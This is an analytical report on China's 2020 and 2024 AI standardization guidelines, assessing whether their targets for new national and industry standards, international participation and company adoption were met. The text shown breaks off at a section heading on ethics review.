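# China's AI standards plans of 2020 and 2024: what was promised and what was issued

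## What the two plans promised, and how to count a standard

A technical standard is a published document that sets common terms, test methods or requirements for companies and authorities to use. In China, ministries and a central standards agency decide which national standards to write, and they publish multi-year plans for fields they consider important. They have published two such plans for artificial intelligence (AI). The Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation AI Standards System, or the 2020 guidelines, came out in mid-2020 with goals for 2021 and 2023. The Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System for the National AI Industry (2024 Edition), or the 2024 guidelines, came out in July 2024 with goals for 2026.

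It is hard to tell whether China met those goals because the 2020 guidelines contain no publication target, and the 2024 guidelines give a number but do not list the standards it includes.

### The 2020 guidelines

The central standards agency, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), issued the 2020 guidelines together with four other bodies: the internet regulator, called the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC); the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); the main economic planning agency, called the National Development and Reform Commission; and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the full text into English as *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2021).

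The agencies wanted to settle the overall design of the system and the relations between standards by 2021. By then they also wanted to "complete pre-research work on more than 20 key standards" covering general technologies such as machine learning, narrower ones such as speech recognition, and ethics. By 2023 they wanted an AI standards system "initially established", with priority for standards on data, algorithms, systems and services. Ten sectors would go first: manufacturing, transport, finance, security, home furnishing, elder care, environmental protection, education, healthcare and justice. The agencies also promised a platform for testing and verifying standards, to serve the public.

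Pre-research is study that comes before anyone formally proposes a standard, and it need not lead to one. China therefore undertook to study 20 standards, not to issue them. The 2023 goal has no number, and the text gives no test for when a system is "initially established".

The document also does not supply a checklist of standards. A table at the end has 63 numbered rows under eight headings, from basic terminology to security and ethics, but the rows describe areas of work and do not name standards. The chapter on industries covers sixteen fields but omits elder care, one of the ten priority sectors.

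### The 2024 guidelines

SESEC's *China Issues the Revised AI Standard System* calls the 2024 guidelines an overhaul of the 2020 version. SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a project that follows Chinese standards policy for the European Commission and the European standards bodies. MIIT now headed the list of issuing agencies, followed by CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC. The Ministry of Science and Technology was no longer on the list. The document is dated 5 June 2024, and the government published it on 2 July.

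It has three numerical targets for 2026, which CSET's translation of the *2024 Edition* (2025) renders as follows:

- over 50 new national and industry standards;
- more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards;
- participation in the formulation of at least 20 international standards.

The first target in the Chinese text, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), reads "新制定国家标准和行业标准50项以上". Translators give the ending as "over 50" or "at least 50", a difference of one standard. The opening, "newly formulated", matters more, because a revised standard should not count toward a target for new ones. SAC separates new standards from revisions in its own planning. Its notice no. 33 of 2026 lists 299 projects, 264 new and 35 revisions. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China to formulate over 50 standards for AI sector by 2026* (2024), left out the word "new".

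The guidelines do not name the fifty standards. They describe seven groups, the last on safety and governance, and a diagram splits the groups into labelled areas such as smart chips, large models and digital humans. There are also fifty of these areas, but this is almost certainly a coincidence, because the draft that MIIT released for comment in January 2024 has the same target of 50 standards and only 45 areas, according to CSET's translation of the *Draft for Feedback* (2024).

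The draft also required at least 60% of standards plans and projects to concern key general technologies or the development of applications. The agencies dropped that requirement from the final version, so fifty standards on chips alone would satisfy the first target.

The final text neither defines an AI standard nor gives a start date for the count. Outside the ministries, nobody can check off the promised standards one by one, and two careful people can reach quite different totals from the same records. The other two targets are even less precise. The guidelines give no method for identifying a company that promotes standards, and "participation" in an international standard could mean leading the work or only commenting on a draft.

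### Who does what

SAC manages the national system. It approves projects, numbers national standards and issues the recommended ones by its own announcement. SAC is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), so the press may credit a batch of standards to either. MIIT issues many of the industry standards relevant to AI. CAC is the main regulator of generative AI services and co-issued both plans.

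Technical committees do most of the drafting. TC260 drafts China's cybersecurity standards, including those on AI security. Most other AI standards fall to SAC/TC28/SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee. The China Electronics Standardization Institute hosts the subcommittee's secretariat. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), the subcommittee also covers risk management, trustworthiness and governance, so its work overlaps with TC260's. For example, SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) notes that the subcommittee's 2025 standard on managing AI risk draws on a safety framework that TC260 developed.

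The National AI Standardization General Group, set up in January 2018, coordinates the rest. It develops the overall system of standards and works out which body should take on each one. SAC and the ministries still issue the standards.

### The kinds of standard

The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (2017) lists five kinds of standard: national, industry, local, group and corporate. The 2024 target covers only national and industry standards.

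A national standard is either mandatory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. Mandatory standards also follow a different approval route, set out in SAMR's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (measures on mandatory national standards, 2020). The responsible ministry proposes the standard and organises drafting and review, SAC approves the project and assigns the number, and the State Council issues the standard or authorises its issue.

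Ministries issue industry standards for their own sectors. These standards are recommended unless a law or the State Council provides otherwise. Under SAMR's *行业标准管理办法* (2023), the measures on industry standards, ministries must not write one where a recommended national standard already exists or where the requirement cuts across sectors. This limits double counting of national and industry standards. It should also push general AI subjects, such as terminology, toward national standards.

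Associations and alliances issue group standards. These don't count toward the 2024 target, but they can become national standards. On 28 January 2026, SAC ordered the conversion of 76 group standards, counted across all subjects, into recommended national standards (notice no. 12 of 2026). It set a project period of six months for the first on the list, a wireless communication standard.

SAC also issues "guidance technical documents", with the prefix GB/Z, for technology that is still developing. These are hard to classify because the rules on national standards cover them, but the law divides national standards only into mandatory and recommended.

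### From proposal to entry into force

The Enterprise Intelligence Maturity Assessment Model (AIMM), a scheme for grading how far a company has adopted AI, shows how a recommended national standard comes about. SESEC reports that the AI subcommittee released a version as a group standard in January 2025. In October 2025, a national standard on the same subject became project 20255438-T-469, with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud among the companies leading it.

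The rules for such a project took effect in March 2023 and are available in English in SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards (2022)* (2022). A technical committee assesses the proposal, a ministry or industry association reviews it, and the committee then applies to SAC with a draft. SAC has a specialist body assess the application and invites public comment, generally for at least 30 days. If SAC agrees to the project, it issues a plan.

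From that point the drafters generally have 18 months to submit a recommended standard for approval, or 24 months for a mandatory one. A working group writes the text, the public has at least 60 days to comment, and the committee then meets to review the draft. After a last check of the documents, SAC approves the standard, numbers it and announces it, at which point it is issued. The standard enters into force after a transition period. If it replaces an older standard, companies may use either one during that period.

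AIMM was still under development in December 2025. If its 18 months ran from October, they end in April 2027, so the project could finish on schedule and still miss the 2026 target. Any recommended standard that SAC planned after June 2025 would also miss the target if its drafters used all the time allowed. To try to stop projects from overrunning, SAC has used its computer system to freeze overdue ones automatically since the start of 2025, under a notice of 31 December 2024 that SESEC summarises.

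SAC published the AI subcommittee's risk standard on 5 October 2025 as GB/T 46347-2025. The number consists of the prefix GB/T, a serial number and the year of issue. Project numbers like AIMM's have no GB prefix, so a reader can usually tell an issued standard from a planned one by the prefix alone.

### The counting rules

From here on, a standard counts toward the 2024 target if it is a new mandatory or recommended national standard, or a new industry standard, that SAC, the State Council or a ministry issued between 2 July 2024 and 31 December 2026. Its Chinese title must contain 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). Each separately numbered part of a series counts as one standard, and translations don't count. The 2020 guidelines set no numerical target, so the same tests of type, issuance and title can only show what had been issued by the end of 2023.

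The count can start from several plausible dates. The strictest is 2 July 2024, when the plan was published. Starting from 5 June 2024, the date on the document, or from 1 January 2024, shortly before the draft with the same target, would include more standards. If the count from July passes fifty, so does the count from either earlier date. If it falls short, an earlier start may take it past fifty. The dates of individual standards also need checking. SESEC gives 29 December 2025 for three standards on large models, GB/T 45288 Parts 1 to 3, but their serial number is about a thousand lower than that of the risk standard from October. They probably came out earlier in the year, though either date falls inside the period.

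The stage at which a standard is counted makes a much larger difference. In the official rules, "formulating" a standard covers everything from proposal to approval and issue, so a standard is newly formulated only once SAC or a ministry has issued it. By December 2025 the General Group and the AI subcommittee had 344 standards in their planned system, 136 national and 208 industry, up from 280 in July. That total is nearly seven times the target, but SESEC does not separate the issued standards in it from the projects.

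Guidance documents could also change the count substantially. At a workshop in April 2026, the subcommittee's working groups reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing, seven of which SESEC lists as GB/Z documents. In December 2025, the subcommittee was also preparing nine such documents on AI agents and nine on grading the intelligence of phones, televisions and other devices. Together, these 25 documents would make up half the target. The main count excludes them because SAC uses the GB/Z form for technology it considers unsettled, and because the agencies promised "standards". If SAC later converts one into a recommended or mandatory standard, the new standard counts.

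Official subject categories are the least reliable guide to how many AI standards were issued. Xinhua's *市场监管总局批准发布一批重要国家标准* (2026) reports that SAC approved 508 national standards in July 2026 and put seven under "AI, robots, smart factories". Yicai's *298项重要国家标准发布 涉及AI、半导体等* (2026) reports that a smaller batch of 298 in September had 47 under "AI, intelligent voice interaction, smart services". Counting that whole September category as AI standards would nearly meet the target with one announcement. The categories change from batch to batch, and neither report breaks its figure down.

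A test based on the title is cruder than a judgement about content, but anyone can repeat it. Yicai's *市场监管总局批准发布一批重要国家标准* (2026) reported a batch of national standards in August 2026. The test counts one standard from that batch, on terminology for AI medical devices, but excludes a mandatory one on the safety of automated driving systems, although smart vehicles are one of the areas in the 2024 guidelines. It would also exclude the planned mandatory standard on basic security requirements for AI agents in SAC's notice no. 41 of 2026, even after issue, because the title contains the Chinese word for "agent" but not the one for "artificial intelligence". Standards like these should be listed by name beside the total, so that readers who prefer a wider definition can add them.

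## What the 2020 plan had produced by the end of 2023

The 2020 guidelines led to a handful of new national AI standards and a longer list of unfinished ones. On 22 December 2023, near the end of the plan's last target year, the AI subcommittee had five published national standards. Other totals are much larger, but most of the standards they include are older than the plan.

### The goals for 2021

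The agencies had promised pre-research on more than 20 key standards by 2021. No official list of these standards is public, nor is any report on whether the agencies finished the work.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute published a broader list in July 2021 in its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*. The General Group and the AI subcommittee guided the work, so it is close to an official record. The institute sorted 215 issued, unfinished and planned standards into the eight parts of the 2020 plan and named ten as near-term priorities.

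Those ten are the closest thing to a public list of the pre-research items, but they are a poor match. Four were already national projects in July 2021, so they had passed the pre-research stage. Two more were group standards being drafted. Only four had no project number, and they covered running deep learning software on different chips, allocating computing power, grading AI services, and privacy in machine learning.

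Some of this study led to national projects. Of the six priority subjects that had no national project in 2021, at least four had one by November 2023, according to the list Xu presented for SESEC in *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023* (2023). The agencies probably did a good part of the pre-research, but an outsider can't tell whether they reached 20.

The agencies also met their goal of settling the system's overall design, at least formally, since the white paper gives every standard a place in it. But the sorting is loose, with at least five standards listed twice. One on voice control of home appliances, for example, appears under both speech and smart homes.

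### What SAC had issued by the end of 2023

SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the best dated count. The subcommittee had 5 published national standards, 11 in drafting, and 9 proposals awaiting SAC's approval as projects. It also had 12 industry standards in drafting and 3 awaiting approval. SESEC mentions no published industry standards.

The figure of 11 is probably too low. Xu's November slides list 12 national projects as new in 2023, and three more, on large models, had project numbers by the December meeting, which makes at least 15. The figure of five covers only one subcommittee, so the national total was probably somewhat higher. Finding an exact total would require searching SAC's database.

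SESEC does not name the five standards, but they almost certainly include GB/T 41867-2022 on terminology, GB/T 42131-2022 on knowledge graphs (facts stored as a network of linked items) and GB/T 42755-2023 on data labelling (marking examples for a machine to learn from).

The 2021 white paper gives a far bigger total. It marks 162 of its 215 entries as issued, of which 20 are group standards and 142 are national or industry standards. A count of its entries by part gives the following:

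| Part of the 2020 plan | Entries in July 2021 | National and industry standards already issued |
|---|---|---|
| Basic standards, such as terminology | 14 | 6 |
| Supporting technology and products | 3 | 3 |
| Basic software and hardware | 6 | 0 |
| Key general technologies | 11 | 0 |
| Key field technologies, such as speech and vision | 60 | 44 |
| Products and services | 30 | 24 |
| Industry applications | 58 | 41 |
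| Security and ethics | 33 | 24 |

All 142 standards date from 2020 or earlier, so few, if any, can have resulted from the plan. They include standards for weeding robots and for budgeting software services in smart cities. Only four have "artificial intelligence" in the title, and all four are parts of a computing vocabulary from 2001 and 2006.

In mid-2021 the list had group standards but no issued national or industry standards in two areas: AI chips and development software, and machine learning and knowledge graphs. By the end of 2023 SAC had started to fill the second gap, given that the institute classes both knowledge graphs and data labelling as key general technologies.

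Standards for chips and software had received plenty of attention, but most were still being drafted. Nine of the twelve projects on Xu's list concern this area, covering subjects such as interfaces for AI chips, the scheduling of computing work and benchmarks for servers. According to SESEC, the subcommittee prioritized this area because China was promoting domestically produced chips, servers and software frameworks, which have to work together.

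The part on field technologies had 60 entries, but 32 of them concerned biometrics such as fingerprints and faces. Five covered computer vision, and only one of those had been issued, as a group standard. Later vision work largely moved out of the national system, because SAC accepts proposals that mainly concern the use of AI in particular industries only as industry standards. Of the eleven industry projects that Xu lists as new in 2023, nine deal with images or video and two with simulation tests for automated driving.

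Progress on the ten priority sectors was uneven too. The white paper has no entries under finance, public security, environmental protection, education or courts, and the three issued healthcare standards it lists are all group standards. The subcommittee set up working groups on medical uses, electric power and smart living in 2023, too late to affect what SAC issued that year.

### Was the system "initially established"?

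The agencies arguably met their 2020 goal by the end of 2023, since they had promised to focus on developing standards for data, algorithms, systems and services, not to publish them. SAC had issued a standard on data labelling, and drafters were working on the evaluation of deep learning algorithms, server benchmarks and the grading of AI services. The AI subcommittee behind the standards dates from March 2020 and had 14 working groups by December 2023, six of them new.

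The plan made less progress on the testing platform it had promised. In 2021 the institute was still recommending that China build a public service platform for AI standards. By December 2023 there was a tool called AISBench, but it covers only AI servers, measuring their performance with different chips and software. Drafters were also trying out several hardware and software standards before publication.

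SAC and the ministries have not published an assessment of the 2023 goal. The closest substitute is a pair of 2023 articles by Zhu, Shen, Shi and colleagues, researchers at an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. In *我国人工智能领域关键通用技术标准化研究*, they sorted issued and unfinished standards by the plan's own categories and concluded that China had "initially established" a standards system for key general technologies, using the same Chinese phrase as the goal. In *我国人工智能关键领域技术标准化研究*, they reached the same conclusion about field technologies and rated China's work on speech and human-computer interaction among the most advanced in the world. They also found uneven development, weak theory and a mismatch between standards and industry, with security and ethics lagging.

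Almost any evidence would support this verdict, because neither the guidelines nor the researchers' abstracts give a test for it. Someone using the white paper's broad count could have declared the system initially established in 2020, when the 142 standards already existed. Someone else could count by title, find about five new standards at the end of 2023, and just as correctly call the system barely started.

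The 2023 goal therefore can't be judged as met or missed. The record supports the narrower claim that China went from a few old vocabulary standards with AI in the title to a small set of new ones, with at least 15 national projects behind them.

### How long the standards took

In the *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee and State Council set a target of cutting the average time to draft a national standard to 18 months or less by 2025, according to the Chinese text.

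Project numbers begin with a year, so individual standards can be checked at least roughly against that figure. For example, the national standards library's catalogue lists 30 December 2022 as the approval date of project 20221791-T-469, on AI management systems. If the first four digits are the year of approval, they give a minimum and maximum drafting time even when the exact date is missing.

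SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* lists the terminology standard as project 20190851-T-469. SAC issued it on 12 October 2022. The work took between about 33 and 45 months, depending on when in 2019 SAC approved the project, so it ran at least 15 months over the target. The delay could also have held up other standards, since the agencies intended the terminology to support drafting them.

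The data labelling standard has a project number from 2020 and a standard number from 2023, so it took between 24 and 48 months. Its drafters could build on a group standard with nearly the same title that came out in 2019.

The white paper gives the knowledge graph standard a 2019 project number, though the same number also appears beside an unrelated project, probably by mistake. SAC issued the standard in 2022, probably after 12 October, because its serial number is higher than that of the terminology standard. If so, the standard again took at least 33 months, and at most 48, from receiving its project number to being issued.

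All three projects took longer than 18 months, even on the most favourable dates. A plan with a three-year horizon therefore had little chance of producing many standards from projects that began after its publication. This isn't evidence that SAC missed its target, which was an average across all subjects for 2025, and all three projects began before the outline existed. Nor is it evidence that AI standards were slower than others.

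Some delays are outside the drafters' control. China intends its standard on AI management systems to be identical to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published only on 18 December 2023. SESEC reports that SAC still had to settle a patent issue with the international bodies after that.

### Large models and the case for a new plan

The 2020 guidelines have no category for large models, which are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of data and can then use for many tasks. Large models that work with text are called large language models.

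The table at the end of those guidelines gives 12 of its 63 rows to language processing, speech and vision, and divides each field into smaller tasks. Under language processing, for instance, text analysis has one row, semantic processing another, and machine translation and question answering share a third. One large language model can do all of these. A standard for testing such a model would have belonged in several rows and in the separate machine learning category.

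At first the drafters fitted large models into an existing series. The first part of that series covered convolutional neural networks, an older design common in image recognition, and a project begun in 2023 added a part on large pre-trained models. Three projects on large models alone followed, covering general requirements, evaluation, and the grading of services. SAC had not yet approved these three in early November 2023, although Xu reports that compliance tests based on them had already begun. They had project numbers by 22 December, but the standards were not published until 2025.

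By then a replacement for the plan was well under way. Xu described the guidelines as under revision in November 2023, before the deadline for their second set of goals. SESEC's report on the December meeting names large models as an important reason and says the old system no longer properly guided future standards. The AI subcommittee, which had to work with the old categories, helped MIIT prepare the revision.

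MIIT made the argument more gently in its January 2024 draft, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). It wrote that large models and other new technologies had brought a wave of breakthroughs, closer integration with industry and deeper international cooperation, which created "an urgent need to improve the system of standards". The final *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* has the same justification. The draft's account of the industry does not mention the 2020 plan or its results, so MIIT justified the new plan by changes in technology without saying whether the old one had succeeded.

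The draft also kept seven of the eleven critical technologies in the 2020 guidelines, some under new names, including speech, vision and knowledge graphs. SESEC describes the list as growing from 5 to 12, but the 2020 guidelines had split the eleven between two parts, which MIIT merged. MIIT dropped brain-inspired computing, quantum computing, pattern recognition, and virtual and augmented reality. It added large models, AI agents, group intelligence, cross-media intelligence (the combined processing of text, images, sound and video) and embodied intelligence, which covers AI in robots and other physical machines.

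For large models, the draft lists general requirements, evaluation, service grading, and the assessment of generated content. The first three match the projects that SAC had approved weeks before, so for large models the new plan partly described work already in progress. Of the 15 or more national projects still unfinished at the end of 2023, at least 13 have "artificial intelligence" in their titles. Each counts toward the 2024 target if SAC issues it within the counting period, even though the work began under the old plan.

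## Whether the 2024 target of more than 50 new standards was met

China has probably passed its target of more than 50 new standards, but no official figure proves it. The agencies count different things over different periods, and the most useful total includes guidance documents, which the main count excludes. China has comfortably met the target for international standards as the plan words it. There seems to be no count of companies to compare with the plan's figure of 1,000.

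### The official figures

Officials gave three totals between June and September 2026:

- On 26 June, SAC told state television that China had "研制发布" (developed and issued) "40余项" (more than 40) national AI standards since the start of 2025, according to Securities Times's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026).
- On 26 August, Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT, told a government press conference that China had "成功研制" (successfully developed) "近200项人工智能关键标准" (nearly 200 key AI standards), according to Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026).
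- In September, SAMR announced a batch of 298 national standards, 47 of them under "人工智能、智能语音交互、智慧服务等" (AI, intelligent voice interaction, smart services and so on).

None of these statements mentions the 2024 target. SAC's statement is the most useful because it gives a start date, specifies the kind of standard and says the standards have been issued. But it doesn't cover the second half of 2024, any industry standards or anything after June 2026.

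Whether the national total passed 50 depends on what SAC included in its count of "more than 40". Taken at face value, that count means at least 41, so ten qualifying standards from the September batch would take the total past 50.

### Guidance documents in SAC's total

One of SAC's examples was a series that grades how intelligent devices are. SAMR's announcement no. 19 of 2026, dated 30 April, lists seven parts of this series, numbered GB/Z 177. SAC's total almost certainly includes these seven parts, which are guidance documents.

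A series on connecting AI agents, which are AI systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, may add to the problem. Ma Aiping's article in Science and Technology Daily, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), gives the series number as GB/Z 185-2026, so these are guidance documents too, although the headline calls them national standards. The headline also counts eight of them, while CCTV News's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026) counts seven national standards. Both reports list the same seven subjects, so one subject may have two parts.

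SAMR presented the agent series on the same day that SAC gave its total. SAC did not say whether the total includes it.

### The count

SAMR also announced two batches between SAC's statement and September, so neither can be part of SAC's June total. Announcement no. 30, dated 2 July, covers the July batch, which included seven standards that SAMR classed as AI. Announcement no. 33, dated 30 July, lists 323 recommended standards, which made up most of the batch that Yicai reported in August. That batch included the terminology standard for AI medical devices.

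The table combines these figures. The first two columns apply the strict rules. The first uses the least favourable assumptions about what SAC included and how many standards in each batch qualify, and the second uses the most favourable. The third column counts every item that officials described as an AI standard, including guidance documents, and uses 41 as SAC's figure.

| | Strict, lowest | Strict, highest | Loose |
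|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's "more than 40", January 2025 to June 2026 | 41 | 49 | 41 |
| Device grading series (guidance) | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Agent connection series (guidance) | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| July batch | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| AI medical device terminology | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total before September** | **27** | **50** | **49** |
| September batch | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| **Total** | **27** | **97** | **96** |

The loose total could reach 112 if SAC meant 49 rather than 41 and left out the agent series. By this loose count, China has issued about 100 national AI standards and easily passed the target of more than 50.

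Whether the target was met on a strict reading depends on the September batch. For national standards alone to pass 50, between 1 and 24 of the 47 AI-related standards in that batch would have to qualify. All 298 standards in the batch are mandatory or recommended, so none has to be excluded as a guidance document. SAMR expects the 47 to regulate the development of AI in fields such as electricity, ports, oil and the home, which suggests that many deal with AI directly. But a standard on voice control could belong to the category without having "artificial intelligence" in its title, and some of the 47 may be revisions rather than new standards.

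SAMR's press statement does not give the 47 titles, so the exact strict total depends on the official list for that batch. That list can be checked in the same way as the July list, which gives each standard's number, title, starting date and any standard it replaces. An entry that replaces nothing is normally new. The July list is in numerical order, so most new standards come near the end, after many revisions of standards on steel, plastics and textiles. Many of the July standards take effect only in February 2027, but this does not affect the count.

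The lowest strict figure, 27, could be lower still. SAC's total may include revisions, or standards without "artificial intelligence" in the title, and removing them would reduce the figure.

The total should also include any new AI standards that SAC issued between July and December 2024, all of which SAC's figure leaves out.

Industry standards could add many more. Ministries issue them in batches without giving a separate AI total, so a reader has to pick out the AI standards by title. For example, a February 2026 list of communications standards, *54项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026), begins with 5G positioning, robots for remote surgery and roadside computers for connected vehicles. If ministries issued 24 of the 208 industry standards in the planned system during the counting period, and all 24 passed the title test, the lowest strict total would exceed 50 even without any standards from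 September.

The target would therefore be missed on the strict count only if SAC's "more than 40" means barely more than 40 and includes both guidance series. More than half of the September standards would also have to fail to qualify, and late 2024 and the ministries would have to add very few standards. This is possible but unlikely, and SAC can still issue more standards before the period closes on 31 December 2026.

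The increase in output is easier to establish than the exact total. Even on the lowest assumptions in the table, SAC issued about 26 national AI standards in the eighteen months to June 2026, compared with the AI subcommittee's five by the end of 2023. The five exclude other committees' standards, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Part of the increase comes from projects that began under the 2020 plan, such as the three large-model standards, so the increase is weak evidence of what the 2024 plan itself started.

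### Why "nearly 200" cannot be compared with the target

MIIT, the ministry that leads the plan, gave a figure almost four times the target. This would settle whether the target was met if both numbers were measured on the same basis, but Xin did not say when the count began, break it down by type of standard, or make clear what stage the standards had reached.

The missing start date matters most. If MIIT's total of nearly 200 includes the 142 older standards in the 2021 white paper, about 50 would be new. If MIIT counted only from July 2024, China would have met its target several times over.

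Xin also did not say whether the total includes group standards or guidance documents. "Key" has no official definition, so the ministry may have left out minor standards or called every standard "key".

It is also uncertain what stage the counted standards had reached. SAC used a verb that includes publication, while Xin spoke only of development, and a standard can be fully drafted but still awaiting approval. In Chinese, the target uses 制定 (formulate), while Xin used 研制 (develop). The English version, Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), uses "formulate", as did Xinhua's 2024 headline about the target, so the two figures look more alike in English than in Chinese.

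### What the new standards cover

The standards that officials chose as examples deal mostly with technical performance and with making products work together.

SAC highlighted the test method for AI servers, the computers that train and run AI models. It wants the method to become a common benchmark for computing products, which would let buyers compare machines with different chips. SAC also highlighted the large-model series, which it said sets common rules from development to deployment.

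The device grading series has a more commercial purpose. Its first two parts give a reference framework and general requirements, and the other five cover mobile devices, small computers, car cockpits, speakers and headphones. Parts 5 and 6 are missing from the April announcement. SAC said the grades would help expose "伪智能" (fake smart) products and support government policies for the industry. The series is only guidance, but it could matter a good deal to manufacturers if subsidies come to depend on a grade.

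The agent series sets rules for agents from different developers to work together. An agent first receives an identity code under the identity management rules. A standard description then states what the agent can do, and the discovery rules allow other systems to find it. The last three subjects are how agents exchange information, how they call outside tools such as a database or a booking system, and the overall architecture. SAMR expects companies to reuse common components instead of building each connection separately, and to be able to trace what an agent has done.

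Standards for particular sectors have also become more prominent. The July group covered manufacturing, electricity, and AI that runs directly on devices, whereas in 2021 the white paper had no entries in several of the old plan's priority sectors.

In CSET's full translation, the 2024 guidelines divide the field into seven groups: common foundations, basic support such as chips and data, key technologies, products and services, industrial uses, other sectors, and safety and governance. The officials give too few examples to count the standards in each group, but the examples suggest which groups still have few.

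Products and services look weakest under the strict rules because their main example, device grading, is covered only by guidance documents. Basic support has the server test, but most of the chip and computing drafts under review in April 2026 were also guidance. Officials named no new standard on common foundations, such as general terminology or an overall architecture for AI. Among the key technologies, large models have full recommended standards, but the agent series is only guidance.

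Safety and governance has more new standards. The risk management standard counts toward the target, as do the 2025 standards on labelling AI-generated content and on generative AI security.

### International standards

The plan called for participation in at least 20 international standards. On 24 November 2026, Sun Wei, deputy head of SAMR's department of standards innovation, said China was leading work on 29 general AI standards and coordinating another 49 for particular sectors. The title of Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) gives the combined total. The general standards cover subjects such as data governance and human-computer interaction, and 15 technical bodies are working on the sectoral ones.

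Leading the work on a standard is clearly a form of participation, and the target doesn't require publication. The 29 general standards alone are enough to meet it. SAMR gave no start date, and some of the work probably began before the plan. But the total would drop below 20 only if at least 59 of the 78 standards fell outside the period.

Whether the target was met would be far less certain if it required published standards. Sun's count of 78 includes work in progress, and only four of the officials' examples have been published. Two of these are on smart water management and may have little to do with AI. The others are the first part of a series on predictive maintenance and ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality for machine learning. Among the officials' unpublished examples, a standard on using AI to run smart cities is an approved project, and a guideline on the risks of generative AI is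 still a proposal.

At the same press conference, SAMR gave a second figure of 78, which is easily confused with the first. SAMR has issued foreign-language versions of 15 national AI standards, in English, Khmer, Lao and other languages, and is arranging for 78 national standards to be translated into 12 languages. These are Chinese standards on subjects such as agents, smart devices and machine vision.

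The translation figure doesn't show that 78 national AI standards have been issued either. Its subjects include agents and devices, and the main series on those subjects are guidance documents. SAC also sometimes plans a standard and its translation at the same time. For example, in notice no. 41 of 2026, SAC ordered work on 29 mandatory standards and on an English version of one mandatory standard.

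### The 1,000 companies

Neither MIIT nor SAC appears to have published a count of companies that promote and apply AI standards. The Chinese text of the target includes "宣贯", which means publicity and training, so a company might qualify by holding a course for its staff without changing any product.

The best available figures are for the agent series, and they are small. According to Ma, more than 80 organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols in 2025, over 30 helped draft the series, and about 27 took part in the first trials from December. These groups overlap and include universities, so their sum would not be a count of companies. Because the figures cover only one series, they can't show that China missed the target across the whole field.

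There is some evidence that companies are using the standards. Huawei and China Telecom were among the trial participants, and Inspur's business software company says it has shown that the agent standards work in its own operations. But Inspur helped write them, and trials before publication are weak evidence of how many other companies will adopt them. SAC said that its AI standards had reduced the industry's development costs, but gave no figures.

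Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI systems comply with the rules. The Chinese reports do not identify those bodies. China led the drafting of this international standard, but its use in Europe does not show how many Chinese companies apply China's new national standards.

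## Ethics and safety standards, and the turn to standards that back regulation

China has issued at least five national standards on AI security since the 2024 guidelines came out. It appears to have issued none on AI ethics since 2020, although both plans promised work on the subject. Regulation most likely explains the difference. CAC needed detailed security standards to apply its rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), but China had no ethics review rules written specifically for AI until 2026.

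### What each plan promised on ethics

In the 2020 guidelines, the agencies gave ethics a prominent place but little detail. They listed it among the subjects for pre-research by 2021 and named the last of the plan's eight parts "security and ethics". In CSET's translation, that part divides security and privacy into six areas, from basic terminology to products such as smart door locks. Its one sentence on ethics proposes standards on how AI services affect "traditional moral ethics and the legal order", with research centred on healthcare, transport and emergency rescue. The list of priorities mentions healthcare and emergency response again. The agencies did not propose a test method or a review procedure.

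The 2024 guidelines replace that heading with "safety and governance", but their plans for ethics are more specific. MIIT and its co-authors listed standards for ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethics review, and wanted ethics requirements to cover the whole life of an AI system. They also added "content identifiers", which mark material as AI-generated, to the security list. SAC issued a standard on content identifiers within eight months, but no comparable standard seems to have come from the ethics items.

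### The missing ethics standards

The best evidence for the first period is a TC260 white paper on AI security standards, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (Yao, Shangguan and colleagues, 2023). It lists 33 Chinese standards, drafts and projects as of May 2023, and none has ethics in its title. Its separate list of foreign and international work does include an ISO/IEC technical report on ethical and societal concerns, published in 2022. The agencies may well have finished their pre-research on ethics by 2021, but it seems not to have led to an issued standard.

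None of the AI standards that officials singled out in 2025 and 2026 is about ethics either, though SAMR's September 2026 batch could include an ethics standard.

More work has been done on guides, which do not count toward the 2024 target. In April 2026, TC260 released a draft of the Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0. According to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), it applies to developers, service providers and users, and authorities may use it as a reference. Even the final version would be advice from a committee, not a national standard approved by SAC. White papers don't count either, because they only describe or recommend work on standards.

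### Ethics review as an alternative

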